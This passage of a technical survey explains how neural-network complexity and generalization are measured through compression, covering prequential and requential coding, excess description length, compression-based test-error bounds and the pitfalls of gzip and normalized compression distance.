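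One can also measure how coarsely a network's weights can be rounded before its loss rises too much, instead of compressing the rounded weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues did this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They limited the weights to a range from −m to m, chose the m that degraded the model least, and rounded every weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels. The critical number of levels is the smallest number that keeps the increase in loss within 0.5. A model that needs 64 levels, for example, needs 6 bits per weight.

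Their purpose was to connect this number to singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters are partly redundant. The theory measures how much room there is around a good set of weights. Consider a model with two parameters:

- If both parameters matter, the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an ellipse, and its area is proportional to ε. Halving ε halves the area, so specifying a point inside it takes one more bit.
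- If the loss ignores one of the parameters, the weights form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε narrows the strip by a factor of 1.41, so specifying a point takes only half a bit more.

In general, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, so each halving of ε takes about λ more bits. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is half the number of parameters when every parameter matters separately, and lower when some are redundant. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a two-part code whose excess length is about λ log n for n data points. This replaces the earlier sections' penalty of (k/2) log n, which assumed that none of the k parameters was redundant. The results of DeMoss and colleagues are consistent with this, since the curves they fitted to their file sizes fall in proportion to the logarithm of the tolerance.

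Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Urdshals and colleagues estimate a local version of it by randomly moving the weights around their trained values and measuring the average rise in loss. Across a wide range of training checkpoints, the critical number of levels rose linearly with this estimate, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect straight line).

The fit is impressive but easier to achieve than it looks. Both quantities rise during training, and two quantities that rise steadily together usually lie close to a line. Some agreement is also expected because both measure how the loss responds when the weights move. Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits. The theory predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, the logarithm of the number of levels, and only as the tolerance approaches zero. Urdshals and colleagues caution that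 their estimates depend on the settings of the sampling method and probably differ from the true values.

In this experiment, the Pythia models needed more levels as training went on, so the later checkpoints count as more complex. In the QuBD measurements, the ratio for smaller Pythia models fell late in training, which makes them simpler. The two results are compatible because rounding does little harm to an early model, even though its weights look random. Anyone who uses complexity as a sign of overfitting first has to decide whether an untrained network should count as simple or complex.

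## Encoding the labels in sequence instead of compressing the model

Measuring a network's complexity by compressing its weight file requires choosing how to round and clip the weights and which compressor to use, and each choice changes the result. Prequential coding avoids these choices because it doesn't encode the weights. It counts the bits needed to send the training labels to someone who can train the same network. Philip Dawid developed the approach in 1984, and "prequential" is short for "predictive sequential".

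### How the code works

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, for example a set of photographs, but only the sender has the labels. They agree in advance on the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and a seed for all random choices. They then proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits a first block of labels with a uniform code, which takes log2 K bits per label for K classes.
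2. Both train the network on all labels sent so far. Because they follow the same procedure, they get identical networks.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the network's predictions. A label to which the network gives probability p takes −log2 p bits, and the receiver can decode it because the receiver's network makes the same predictions.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels are left.

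The total is the prequential code length. The receiver can then train on all the labels to obtain the final network, so the sender never has to transmit its weights.

As an example, take 800 labels from four classes, so the uniform code needs 2 bits per label or 1,600 bits in total. The sender uses blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400 labels. Two learners, A and B, have these made-up losses on each block before they train on it:

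| Labels in block | Labels already seen | Loss per label, A | Bits, A | Loss per label, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 150 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 1.7 | 340 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.6 | 240 | 1.5 | 600 |
| **Total** | | | **790** | | **1,330** |

After training on all 800 labels, both learners have a training loss of 0.05 bits per label, or 40 bits in total. The prequential regret is the code length minus this total, which is 750 bits for A and 1,290 for B. B has a higher regret despite the same training loss because its predictions for new labels barely improved as it saw more of them. It must therefore have reached its low training loss mostly by memorizing.

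Prequential coding tests the network on each block after the first before training on it. The final network can therefore learn from all the labels, but the method still tests on unseen data, unlike compressing a weight file.

### Labels for MNIST and CIFAR-10

The traditional way to calculate a neural network's description length was a variational code. It describes each weight by a normal distribution instead of an exact number, and training adjusts the widths so that unimportant weights take few bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared it with prequential coding on two sets of images. They used blocks that roughly doubled in size, with the first ending at 8 or 10 labels:

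| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 | 10% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(The paper's text gives slightly worse variational figures, 24.1 kilobits for MNIST and an accuracy of 61.6% for CIFAR-10.)

The result was surprising because variational training explicitly minimizes description length, while the prequential networks were trained in the ordinary way. Each row uses the network that gave the shortest code, and the best variational networks were small. The table therefore compares the best result from each method, not the two methods on the same network.

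The 45.3 kilobits are enough to reconstruct both the labels and the network. By Freeborn's definition, such a network compresses its labels. The classical penalty of ½ log2 n bits per parameter would have led to the opposite conclusion, because for a million weights and 50,000 labels it comes to 7.8 million bits, 47 times the length of the plain list of labels.

Large networks do badly on the first few blocks, where they overfit a handful of images. On CIFAR-10, the best network needed fewer bits per label than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total was not lower than the uniform code's until after 5,000. Blier and Ollivier reduced the total to 34.6 kilobits by using whichever of several models was best for each block. Varying only the number of training epochs of a single network gave 34.9 kilobits.

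Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, later reached code lengths of about 31.9 kilobits for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for MNIST. They trained one network continuously, replaying earlier examples, instead of retraining from scratch for each block. In one comparison, three additional techniques, one of which corrects the network's confidence after each batch, shortened the code by 28%. The labels and the basic network design were the same, so a prequential code length is an upper bound that also depends on how well the network is trained.

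Their paper also gives a case where code length reveals needless complexity that ordinary validation misses. Each image combined three handwritten digits, one per color channel (red, green and blue), and the label was always the red digit. After 100,000 examples, networks given one, two or all three channels had nearly the same loss on held-out data. The labels' code was about 430 bits shorter with the red-only network, because the other networks needed roughly their first 2,000 examples to learn to ignore the irrelevant digits.

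### Is the regret the length of a model?

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the regret of a two-part code is at least the length of the model's description. A prequential code has no separate part for the model, so its regret is less directly connected to the model's complexity. Blier and Ollivier interpret this regret as the information that the trained weights contain about the labels. On a graph of loss against the number of labels seen, the regret is the area between the learning curve and the final loss. In this sense, a model is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

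Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether this area predicts what networks learn. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, and in some experiments so did a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The researchers measured the area for each feature by training on images in which they had shuffled all the other features.

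In a made-up example, colour takes 50 bits to learn and leaves a loss of 0.6 bits per label, while shape takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. Shape then gives the shorter total description once there are more than 950/0.4 = 2,375 labels. Marty and colleagues calculated such crossover points for many versions of the task, compared them with the training-set sizes at which real networks switched features, and found a correlation of 0.976. This is good evidence that the area ranks features by how hard they are to learn, at least when the features are cleanly separable.

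The regret is still not the length of a code for the network. The receiver needs all 790 bits to rebuild network A, and no known procedure rebuilds it from 750. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the subtraction a "non-rigorous" heuristic.

Yang and colleagues prove a weaker connection. If the training inputs stay fixed while the labels are repeatedly drawn from their true probabilities, and a network is trained on each draw, some sets of weights may come up more often than others. A set that comes up with frequency f has a description length of −log2 f. They show that the expected regret is at least the expected description length in this sense, not counting bits due to random choices in training.

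The theorem assumes that the trained network gives the true training labels at least as high a probability as an observer would who knew the inputs, the training procedure and the final weights, but not the labels. This assumption fails for underfitted networks, which give the training labels a low probability. It also fails under strong memorization, when the observer could infer the labels almost exactly from the weights. Yang and colleagues say that nobody can check the assumption directly for a real network.

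For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, it matters little if the condition fails. If training involves no randomness, the labels determine the weights, so the weights cannot take more bits to describe than the labels do. The expected description length of the weights is therefore at most the expected prequential code length, whether or not the condition holds. The regret is that code length minus the final training loss, which was only 40 bits in the example.

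The theorem's definition of "description length" is a greater limitation. If every photograph has only one possible label, redrawing the labels changes nothing, so deterministic training always produces the same weights. Their description length is then zero, even if the network has memorized every example. On a task with clean labels, nearly all the regret must therefore come from something other than description length, and the theorem does not explain why regret would track overfitting.

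Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee on test error, but it covers only a fixed, finite test set that a random split has separated from the training set. In the form they state, the guarantee allows a test error of 100% whatever the regret is. The frequencies of the weights depend on which examples the network trained on, so the description must also specify the split, which takes about 24,300 bits for 15,000 training and 10,000 test examples. A description that specifies the split could label every training example correctly and every test example wrongly.

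### Regret and overfitting in 639 networks

The evidence that regret is a sign of overfitting is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a subset of 15,000 images, and varied the depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed. They divided the labels into up to 40 blocks, each increasing the number of labels seen by about 14%. Across the networks with a training accuracy above 85%, the Pearson correlation between regret and the generalization gap in loss was 0.92. The correlation between the same gap and an estimate of the information that the weights hold about the training data was 0.25.

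The estimate of information in the weights performs poorly by comparison. A measure that adds the information in the network's internal representations reached 0.84. When only the ranking of the networks counts, regret and the combined measure are even closer, at 0.88 and 0.84.

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they trained 99 networks and again found correlations of about 0.9 or higher. Of these networks, 87 had the same architecture and differed only in weight decay, dropout or random variation between runs. Three networks had negative regret, meaning the final network encoded the training labels worse than the sequence of earlier networks had. Strong weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%. The theorem's condition fails for such underfitted networks, and their regret cannot be an upper bound on a description length because a description length is never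 negative.

Part of the correlation comes from the definitions, because both quantities subtract the final training loss. The generalization gap subtracts it from the test loss, and the regret per label subtracts it from the average loss on blocks the network had not yet seen. The last block is also the largest, with about 12% of the labels, and the network that encodes it has trained on the other 88%, so its loss on that block is close to an ordinary validation loss. Yang and colleagues compare regret with information-based measures but not with the loss on the last block alone, which would take far less training to calculate.

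### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the test loss instead of the training loss. Excess description length (EDL) is the prequential code length minus the number of labels times the final network's average loss on test data. Suppose learner A has a test loss of 0.4 bits per label and learner B has 1.4:

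| | A (bits) | B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential code length | 790 | 1,330 |
| Test loss × 800 | 320 | 1,120 |
| **EDL** | **470** | **210** |
| Generalization gap × 800 | 280 | 1,080 |
| **Prequential regret** | **750** | **1,290** |

The regret is always the sum of the EDL and the generalization gap over all labels. EDL measures how much the learner absorbed that helps on new data, so it is higher for A, which learned more. The regret also includes whatever helps only on the training data. A large regret can therefore mean that a network has memorized its data or that it has learned a difficult task.

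Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a language model something new from fine-tuning that brings out an ability it already had. They illustrate it with simplified cases:

- **Random labels.** Nothing in the labels carries over to new data, so the EDL is about zero. The regret of a network that memorizes them is at least about as long as the uniform code, because random labels are incompressible.
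- **One informative label.** Suppose eight rules are equally plausible and only one predicts the label 1 for a certain input. If the label is 1, encoding it takes 3 bits, although there are only two possible labels, and only one rule remains.
- **Rare inputs.** A rule that saves 1 bit per label on 5% of inputs improves the average test loss by only 0.05 bits.
- **Separate concepts.** If a task consists of 100 unrelated concepts and one example is enough to learn each, the EDL per example rises until about 179 examples and then falls. Early on, most test questions concern concepts the model has not met, so little of what it has learned shows up in the test loss.
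- **Answer format.** A model may learn the wording of an answer long before it learns to answer correctly. This can distort the EDL early in training, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

EDL is provably non-negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. Training well past the point of overfitting violates this condition and can make EDL negative, so a clearly negative value is a sign of overfitting. But calculating EDL requires a test set, and the loss on that set would already reveal the overfitting.

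### Text with high entropy

Prequential coding has a further weakness with language models, because text is much less predictable than image labels. The code must reproduce the training text exactly, including the parts no model could predict. Qiu and colleagues trained networks with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens (pieces of text or images) and found that the prequential code was longer than the weights stored uncompressed at 32 bits each.

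Their alternative, requential coding, describes a student network that trains on text it generates. The sender and receiver share a random seed, so both can generate the same list of candidate texts from the student. Only the sender has the teacher network, which trains on real data. At each step, the sender uses the teacher to pick one candidate, so that the chosen texts follow the teacher's probabilities. The sender transmits only the candidate's position in the list, which takes few bits when the student and teacher assign similar probabilities. Requential coding used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding, and its total was also well below the prequential regret.

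Qiu and colleagues also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the code length grew with every pass, an increase that the final weight file would not record. A bound on test loss that combined training loss and code length was lowest after about one pass and then rose, which predicts gradual overfitting.

The requential code describes the student rather than the teacher. Its length can only grow, even if the network later forgets what it learned, so it could not show the fall in complexity that DeMoss and colleagues measured when networks moved from memorizing to generalizing. Calculating the length takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. Sending a network this way can be prohibitively slow, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of bits per step.

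### Costs and choices

Prequential coding doesn't require choosing a serialization, and the uniform code is a natural reference point. But the result depends on the block schedule. If the sender had used two blocks of 400 for learner A, the first would have taken 800 bits and the second 240. The regret would have been 1,000 bits instead of 750, even though the final network would have been the same.

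Smaller blocks give a shorter code but require more training. With the schedule of Yang and colleagues, training on all the blocks takes roughly six times as much computation as training the final network once. A typical CIFAR-10 run took 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor, and all 540 networks took several thousand hours.

To save time, they started each block from the previous block's weights instead of from scratch. Bornschein and colleagues found that networks trained this way sometimes generalize worse than networks trained from scratch on the same data. On CIFAR-100, retraining from scratch gave the shortest codes when the computing budget was large. The regret of a network trained in stages may therefore differ from that of the network one would normally use.

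The order of the examples also affects the result. Donoway and colleagues note that random shuffling adds variation without changing the average, and advise using the same order for every model or averaging over several orders. The learning rate and other training settings change the result too, so two designs are easiest to compare when both use the same procedure.

Calculating the regret requires the training data and the full training procedure. If a developer publishes only a model's weights, others can use only methods that work on the weights themselves.

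## From compressed size to a guarantee on test error

If a trained model fits in a small enough file, the file size and the training error together give an upper limit on the test error. The limit holds for any training procedure and requires no held-out data. Most saved networks are far too large for the limit to be useful, but researchers have found ways to train networks that are small enough.

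### Why a short model rarely fits by luck

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of new examples. The chance that it makes no mistakes on 1,000 training examples is 0.9^1,000, or about one in 2^152. With enough bad models to choose from, one would fit by luck, as in Grünwald and Langford's infinite list. But there are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of 100 bits or less, so the chance that any bad model among them fits the whole sample is below one in 2^51. For descriptions of up to 200 bits, the same calculation gives a bound above 1, which provides no guarantee.

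Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, use this argument to explain why a short model that fits its data is unlikely to overfit. It extends to models that make some training mistakes:

1. Before seeing the data, choose a prefix-free code for models, in which no model's code is the beginning of another's. As with the code words in the first section, a code of K bits uses up a share 2^−K, and the shares add up to at most 1.
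2. For any single model and n independent examples, the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
3. Choose a total failure probability δ, such as 5%, and give each model the part δ × 2^−K. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that part and solving for t gives the model's margin.
4. The chance that any model at all exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the parts, which is at most δ. Adding up the chances in this way is called a union bound.

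With probability at least 1 − δ, every model therefore satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length of the model's code in bits, not its Kolmogorov complexity. A compressor that misses patterns makes K larger and the guarantee weaker, but the guarantee remains valid. Because the inequality holds for all models at once, it also holds for the one that training selected. Unlike the guarantee of Yang and colleagues for a fixed test set, it covers new examples, provided they come from the same source as the training data. (Sample compression schemes, which Garatti and Campi (2026) study in *Learning by Compression*, are a different idea, since they keep a few training examples from which the model can be rebuilt and count those examples instead of the bits in a file.)

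For a model with no training mistakes, the first argument gives a better limit without the square root, (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. The table shows how long a model's code may be, ignoring δ, which at 5% adds the equivalent of only 4.3 bits:

| Training examples | Square-root term of 0.1 | Square-root term of 1 | No training mistakes, test error at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,554 (modular addition) | 74 bits | 0.9 KB | 46 bytes |
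| 60,000 (MNIST) | 1,731 bits (216 bytes) | 22 KB | 1.1 KB |
| 1.28 million (ImageNet) | 36,900 bits (4.6 KB) | 460 KB | 23 KB |

For the square-root term to be 0.1, the compressed model can use only about one bit for every 35 examples. At 2.9 bits per example the term reaches 1, and the bound is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. A model that memorizes its training labels cannot get a useful guarantee. For example, a lookup table for n random yes-or-no labels needs n bits, which gives an upper limit of 59% on test error, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

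### What the file has to contain

The derivation fails if the code is not prefix-free. There are 2^1,000 files of exactly 1,000 bits, so files of that length alone would use up the budget of 1. Stating the file's length first fixes this. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) allow 2 log2 K bits for the length, which replaces K ln 2 in the formula with K ln 2 + 2 ln K. This adds 21 bits for a file of 1,700 bits. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use a slightly better code for the length, which adds 17 bits. A gzip file marks its own end, so it doesn't need this addition if the decoder stops there.

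The file must also contain everything that depends on the training data and is needed to rebuild the model. Lamb and colleagues include the rounded weights, the scale factors for undoing the rounding, and the random seed. The architecture and the decompressor add nothing to the file size, because they were fixed beforehand.

Choices made after seeing the data are allowed if the file records them. Recording which of 1,000 settings was best takes 10 bits. Someone can therefore break the earlier rule of fixing the format before measuring, as long as they count the extra bits. If they try 16 formats and keep the shortest file, they have to add 4 bits to its size.

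### Why saved networks give empty bounds

A general-purpose compressor can use too many bits to give a useful guarantee, even for a small decision tree. The six-split tree in the earlier example misclassified 150 of 1,000 rows, and its text compressed to 144 bytes, or 1,152 bits. This makes the square-root term 0.63 and the limit on test error 78%, which is useless for two classes. A direct code with thresholds from a grid fixed in advance would describe the same tree in about 100 bits, lowering the term to 0.19 and the limit to 34%.

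For neural networks the gap is much larger, because about 23 bits of every 32-bit weight are random. The bound becomes vacuous at 2.9 bits per example, so a network trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 could have at most about 6,300 such weights.

Removing the random digits helps, but not enough to give a useful guarantee for the modular-arithmetic networks of DeMoss and colleagues. For addition, the square-root term is around 5 for their smallest files, and it would be 3.4 even for a plain list of all the correct answers.

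By contrast, a 40-character program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder is 320 bits long and makes no mistakes on the training data, so the bound guarantees a test error of at most about 9%. The network that learned the same rule predicts just as well, but its file is too long for the bound to give the same guarantee.

### Training a network to have a short description

Better results came from making the network easy to describe. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) obtained the first informative bounds for networks of practical size by training them in the ordinary way and then compressing them. It calls these bounds "far from tight", and estimates that a network with 90% training and 70% test accuracy would need to fit in about 30 KB for a sharp bound, a tenth of the size it achieved. This is consistent with the formula above, which at 30 KB limits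 the test error to about 36%, against an actual 30%.

Lotfi and colleagues instead restricted training itself, in three steps:

1. **A small subspace.** Start from random weights and allow them to change only in d random directions, where d is far smaller than the number of weights. A seed fixed in advance generates both the starting weights and the directions, so only d numbers need describing.
2. **Quantization.** Round each of the d numbers to one of a few levels. Training adjusts the levels along with the numbers, so the network adapts to the rounding.
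3. **Arithmetic coding.** Encode the rounded numbers with an arithmetic coder.

For example, suppose 1,000 numbers take seven levels, with an entropy of 1.5 bits per number. Coding the numbers takes 1,500 bits. Each level needs 16 bits for its value and 10 for its frequency, which adds 182 bits, and the arithmetic coder adds up to 2 more. The total is at most 1,684 bits, just within the 1,731 that give a term of 0.1 on MNIST.

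A larger d lets the network fit the training data better but lengthens the description, so there is a best value for each dataset, as in MDL. Lotfi and colleagues also used a sharper inequality from PAC-Bayes theory, which generalizes the argument above from single models to probability distributions over models. Their limits on the test error were:

| Dataset | Error from guessing | Best earlier limit | Limit of Lotfi and colleagues |
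|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 21.7% | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 90.0% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

The limits are informative but loose. On CIFAR-10, the network behind Blier and Ollivier's shortest prequential code was wrong on only 6.7% of test images. The limits did respond to structure in the data, getting worse when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the images' pixels and better when training started from a network already trained on other images.

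Training a network on part of the data and then describing only how the final network differs from it gives much lower limits, 16.6% for CIFAR-10 and 40.9% for ImageNet. But Lotfi and colleagues found that testing the first network on the remaining data gave a comparable limit, so in this case compression adds little to an ordinary held-out test.

A guarantee for a simplified network also does not automatically cover the original. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) proves a version that does. It replaces the training error with the share of training examples that the original network classifies wrongly, or correctly by only a narrow margin, since small changes in the output cannot flip a prediction made by a wide margin. For any input, including those outside the training set, the compression must rarely change the output much. The theorem leaves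 its constant factors unspecified, so it does not give a numerical bound on a particular network's test error.

### Language models

The derivation also needs independent examples and a bounded loss, but the tokens in a document depend on one another, and the loss on a token has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated each document as one example. They also mixed every prediction with a small share of uniform guessing, which gives every token a minimum probability and so limits the loss.

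To shorten the description, they combined the random subspace with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. The resulting upper bound on the loss was about 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing, and the bound on the next-token error rate was about 96%. These were the first informative bounds for large language models, and they improved as the models grew to more than 800 million parameters.

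Until 2026, the best bounds on test error for language models came from rounding trained weights to 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues obtained better bounds with the requential code of a student network. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, the code used close to 1 bit per parameter.

The per-token bound depends on C, the length of the code in nats (natural-log units) divided by the number of training tokens. Apart from a term for how much the loss varies, it limits the gap between training and test loss to C ln V + √(2C), where V is the vocabulary size. With 20 training tokens per parameter and V of about 50,000, a code of 4 bits per parameter gives C = 0.139 and a limit of about 2.0 nats per token. A code of 1 bit per parameter gives C = 0.035 and a limit of about 0.64. Random guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats per token.

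Qiu and colleagues beat the 4-bit bound even when they assumed that rounding did not harm the network. The code length per parameter also fell as models grew, which made the guarantee tighter. At the same loss, networks with a hundred times as many parameters had shorter codes, although a parameter count would have ranked the larger networks as more complex. The guarantee covers only the student network, so it does not bound the teacher's test error.

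### A ten-byte change to a large model

The tightest limits on test error come from models that need to learn very little. Lamb and colleagues adapted safety classifiers to new sets of labelled examples. These classifiers are language models of up to 8 billion parameters that judge whether a prompt or a response is unsafe. Only the adaptation counts towards K, because the original classifier existed before the new examples.

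Their method, LoRA-GT, trains as little as one number per layer. In a model with 32 layers and 2 bits per number, these take 64 bits. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so LoRA-GT uses one scale for all layers. The numbers and the scale then take 80 bits, or ten bytes, and the seed adds a little more. The table compares LoRA-GT with ordinary LoRA across five classifiers, with δ at 5%:

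| Benchmark | Training examples | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT limit | LoRA test error | LoRA limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14–20% | 36–40% | 9–11% | 100% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13–20% | 26–31% | 8–12% | 100% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 14–28% | 18–32% | 11–12% | 100% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16–21% | 17–23% | 14–15% | 100% |

On BeaverTails, the limit is within two percentage points of the actual test error. The limit is valid only if the original classifiers had not already been trained on these public benchmarks, and Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any such training.

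The choice of compressor mattered much less than the form of the adaptation. Brotli produced files 5% to 17% smaller than gzip's. For one adaptation of 2,016 bits, gzip saved only 24 bits and LZMA made the file longer. Lamb and colleagues therefore kept the raw file whenever it was shorter, and added one bit to record which version they used.

Rounding to 2 bits per number gave the best limits on average on the two benchmarks with few examples, and 4 bits did on the two with many, because extra bits raise the limit less when there are more examples.

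### Certifying a model and detecting overfitting

In every row of the table, ordinary LoRA had the lowest test error but a vacuous bound on it. Its descriptions on BeaverTails took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, or at least 2.7 bits per example. Treating a long description as a sign of overfitting would have meant rejecting the better models.

The bound therefore implies that a short model with a low training error is very likely to have a low test error. It does not help predict whether a long model with a low training error will generalize well.

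The same argument gives a minimum size for overfitted models. If a model makes no mistakes on 60,000 training examples but is wrong on 30% of new ones, it almost certainly takes at least 3.9 KB to encode with any prefix-free code fixed in advance. Nearly every saved neural network is larger than that, including those that generalize well, so exceeding this size is not evidence of overfitting.

Held-out data give a similar guarantee far more easily when labels are plentiful. For a model fixed in advance, K drops out of the formula, and 150 held-out examples give a margin of 0.1 at δ = 5%. On MNIST, the compression bound gives the same margin only if the model fits into 216 bytes.

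Lamb and colleagues compared limits on test error from compression with limits from held-out data. The compression limits were tighter when only a small share of the data was held out, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out limits became tighter once about 10% of the data was held out on the two small benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two limits stayed within 3 percentage points of each other.

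They also used each approach to choose among nine versions of LoRA-GT for one classifier. Choosing by compression limit gave an average test error of 21.7% over the four benchmarks, while choosing by error on a held-out tenth of the data gave 20.9%. On Egida, the shortest version had the best compression limit, but its test error was 20.4%, compared with 16.8% for a longer version. With 792 examples, the longer version's extra bits raised the limit by more than its better fit lowered it.

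## Where compressed size misleads, and how to check it

A guarantee on test error still holds if the compressor is poor, but a comparison between two models can be misleading. Even if both models overfit equally, one may compress to a smaller size because of its file's length, the distance between repeats in the file, the order of its hidden units or how a tool wrote it to disk.

### Randomness from a short program

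Cosma Shalizi's *Complexity, Entropy and the Physics of gzip* tests gzip on strings whose Kolmogorov complexity is known to be small. A program prints N characters, each 0 or 1, using a pseudo-random number generator with a fixed seed. The compiled program takes 15,574 bytes, and stating N takes at most four more. Together these are an upper bound on the K of the output:

| Characters printed | Program and N (bytes) | gzip file (bytes) |
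|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 15,577 | 15,970 |
| 1 million | 15,577 | 158,925 |
| 100 million | 15,578 | 15,895,975 |

At 100 million characters, the gzip file is about a thousand times longer than the program that prints the string. Shalizi also adds the decompressor's 53,716 bytes to each gzip size, which is right for an upper bound on K. This doesn't affect comparisons between files, because every file needs the same decompressor.

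The compressed size does not show that a generator produced the string. gzip uses 1.27 bits per character, about what it needs for coin tosses. A better statistical method also fails. Shalizi fitted a hidden Markov model to the same strings with a program called CSSR and got an entropy rate of exactly one bit per character for the longer ones. The true rate is zero, because the generator eventually repeats itself. The compressed size matches the random baseline and different compressors agree, but all of them are wrong about the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The only way to tell is to find out how the file was made, including whether a program generated it from a seed.

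### Short files and distant repeats

On short files, the compressor's overhead can take up more bytes than the content, as in Ratsaby's smaller rule files. One way to cancel the overhead is to lengthen the file and measure how much the compressed size grows. When Shalizi tried this with 10 extra characters, the growth ranged from 0.1 to 1 byte per character, depending on the length of the file. With 1,000 extra characters, it stayed between 0.16 and 0.21, so the method needs an extension of about a thousand characters to give a stable result.

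The Lempel-Ziv formula that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to output strings has no file overhead, but it is still unreliable on short strings. Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022), in *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, note that it often gives a random string of n bits a value much larger than n. They rescale the values so that the simplest string a system can produce gets 0 and the most complex gets the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Rescaling preserves the ranking within one system but does not make values from different systems comparable.

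Long files run into the limits of the compressor's memory. The clearest evidence comes from the normalized compression distance, which Rudi Cilibrasi and Paul Vitányi proposed for measuring how similar two files x and y are:

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Here xy is one file followed by the other. If x and y are identical, the second copy should add almost nothing to the compressed size, so the distance from a file to itself should be close to 0. Cebrián, Alfonseca and Ortega (2005), in *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance*, found that this fails when the files do not fit in the compressor's window.

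The historian Chad Black ran into the same problem with descriptions of criminal cases from Ecuador's national archive, sorted by decade. The longest file, for the 1780s, held 231 KB of text. *Clustering with Compression for the Historian* (2011) reports its distance to itself as 0.975 with zlib, 0.288 with bzip2 and 0.002 with LZMA. With zlib, the 1780s file was slightly closer to the 1790s file, at 0.972, than to itself. Black also summarizes the ranges that Cebrián and colleagues found for a file's distance to itself. With gzip, it is below 0.1 for small files but soon exceeds 0.9 beyond 32 KB. With bzip2, it stays between 0.2 and 0.3 up to 900 KB, and with PPMZ, a version of PPM, it stays below about 0.1 at any size.

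Gzip can also miss repeats inside a weight file. Suppose a layer has 10,000 inputs and stores each weight in 32 bits, so each hidden unit's weights take 40,000 bytes. If two neighbouring units are exact copies, gzip cannot use the repeat because the first copy lies outside its 32 KB window. At 8 bits per weight, the copies are 10,000 bytes apart and gzip finds them. With 32-bit weights, gzip misses copies of neighbouring units once a layer has more than about 8,000 inputs, so a plot of compressed size against number of inputs could bend there for reasons unrelated to learning.

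Borbely (2015), in *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware*, tested four compressors on standard files of up to 51 MB by compressing each file joined to a copy of itself. With zlib and bzip2, the second copy added far more than it should. LZMA and PPMZ did much better, but their excess also grew with the size of the file, and LZMA's jumped at around 8 MB. Borbely then used the distance to assign 500 Android apps to four families of malware, by finding the nearest of four reference apps, one from each family. The table gives the percentage of apps assigned correctly:

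| Compressor | All sizes | Reference apps under 200 KB | All apps under 200 KB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA | 59.7 | 82.5 | 75.9 |
| PPMZ | 44.4 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| zlib | 33.3 | 29.2 | 37.9 |
| bzip2 | 29.8 | 75.4 | 89.7 |

bzip2 is the worst of the four on large files and the best on small ones. Changing the layout of the files also helped. When Borbely cut both files into chunks and placed similar chunks side by side, bzip2's score on all sizes rose from 29.8% to 52.2%.

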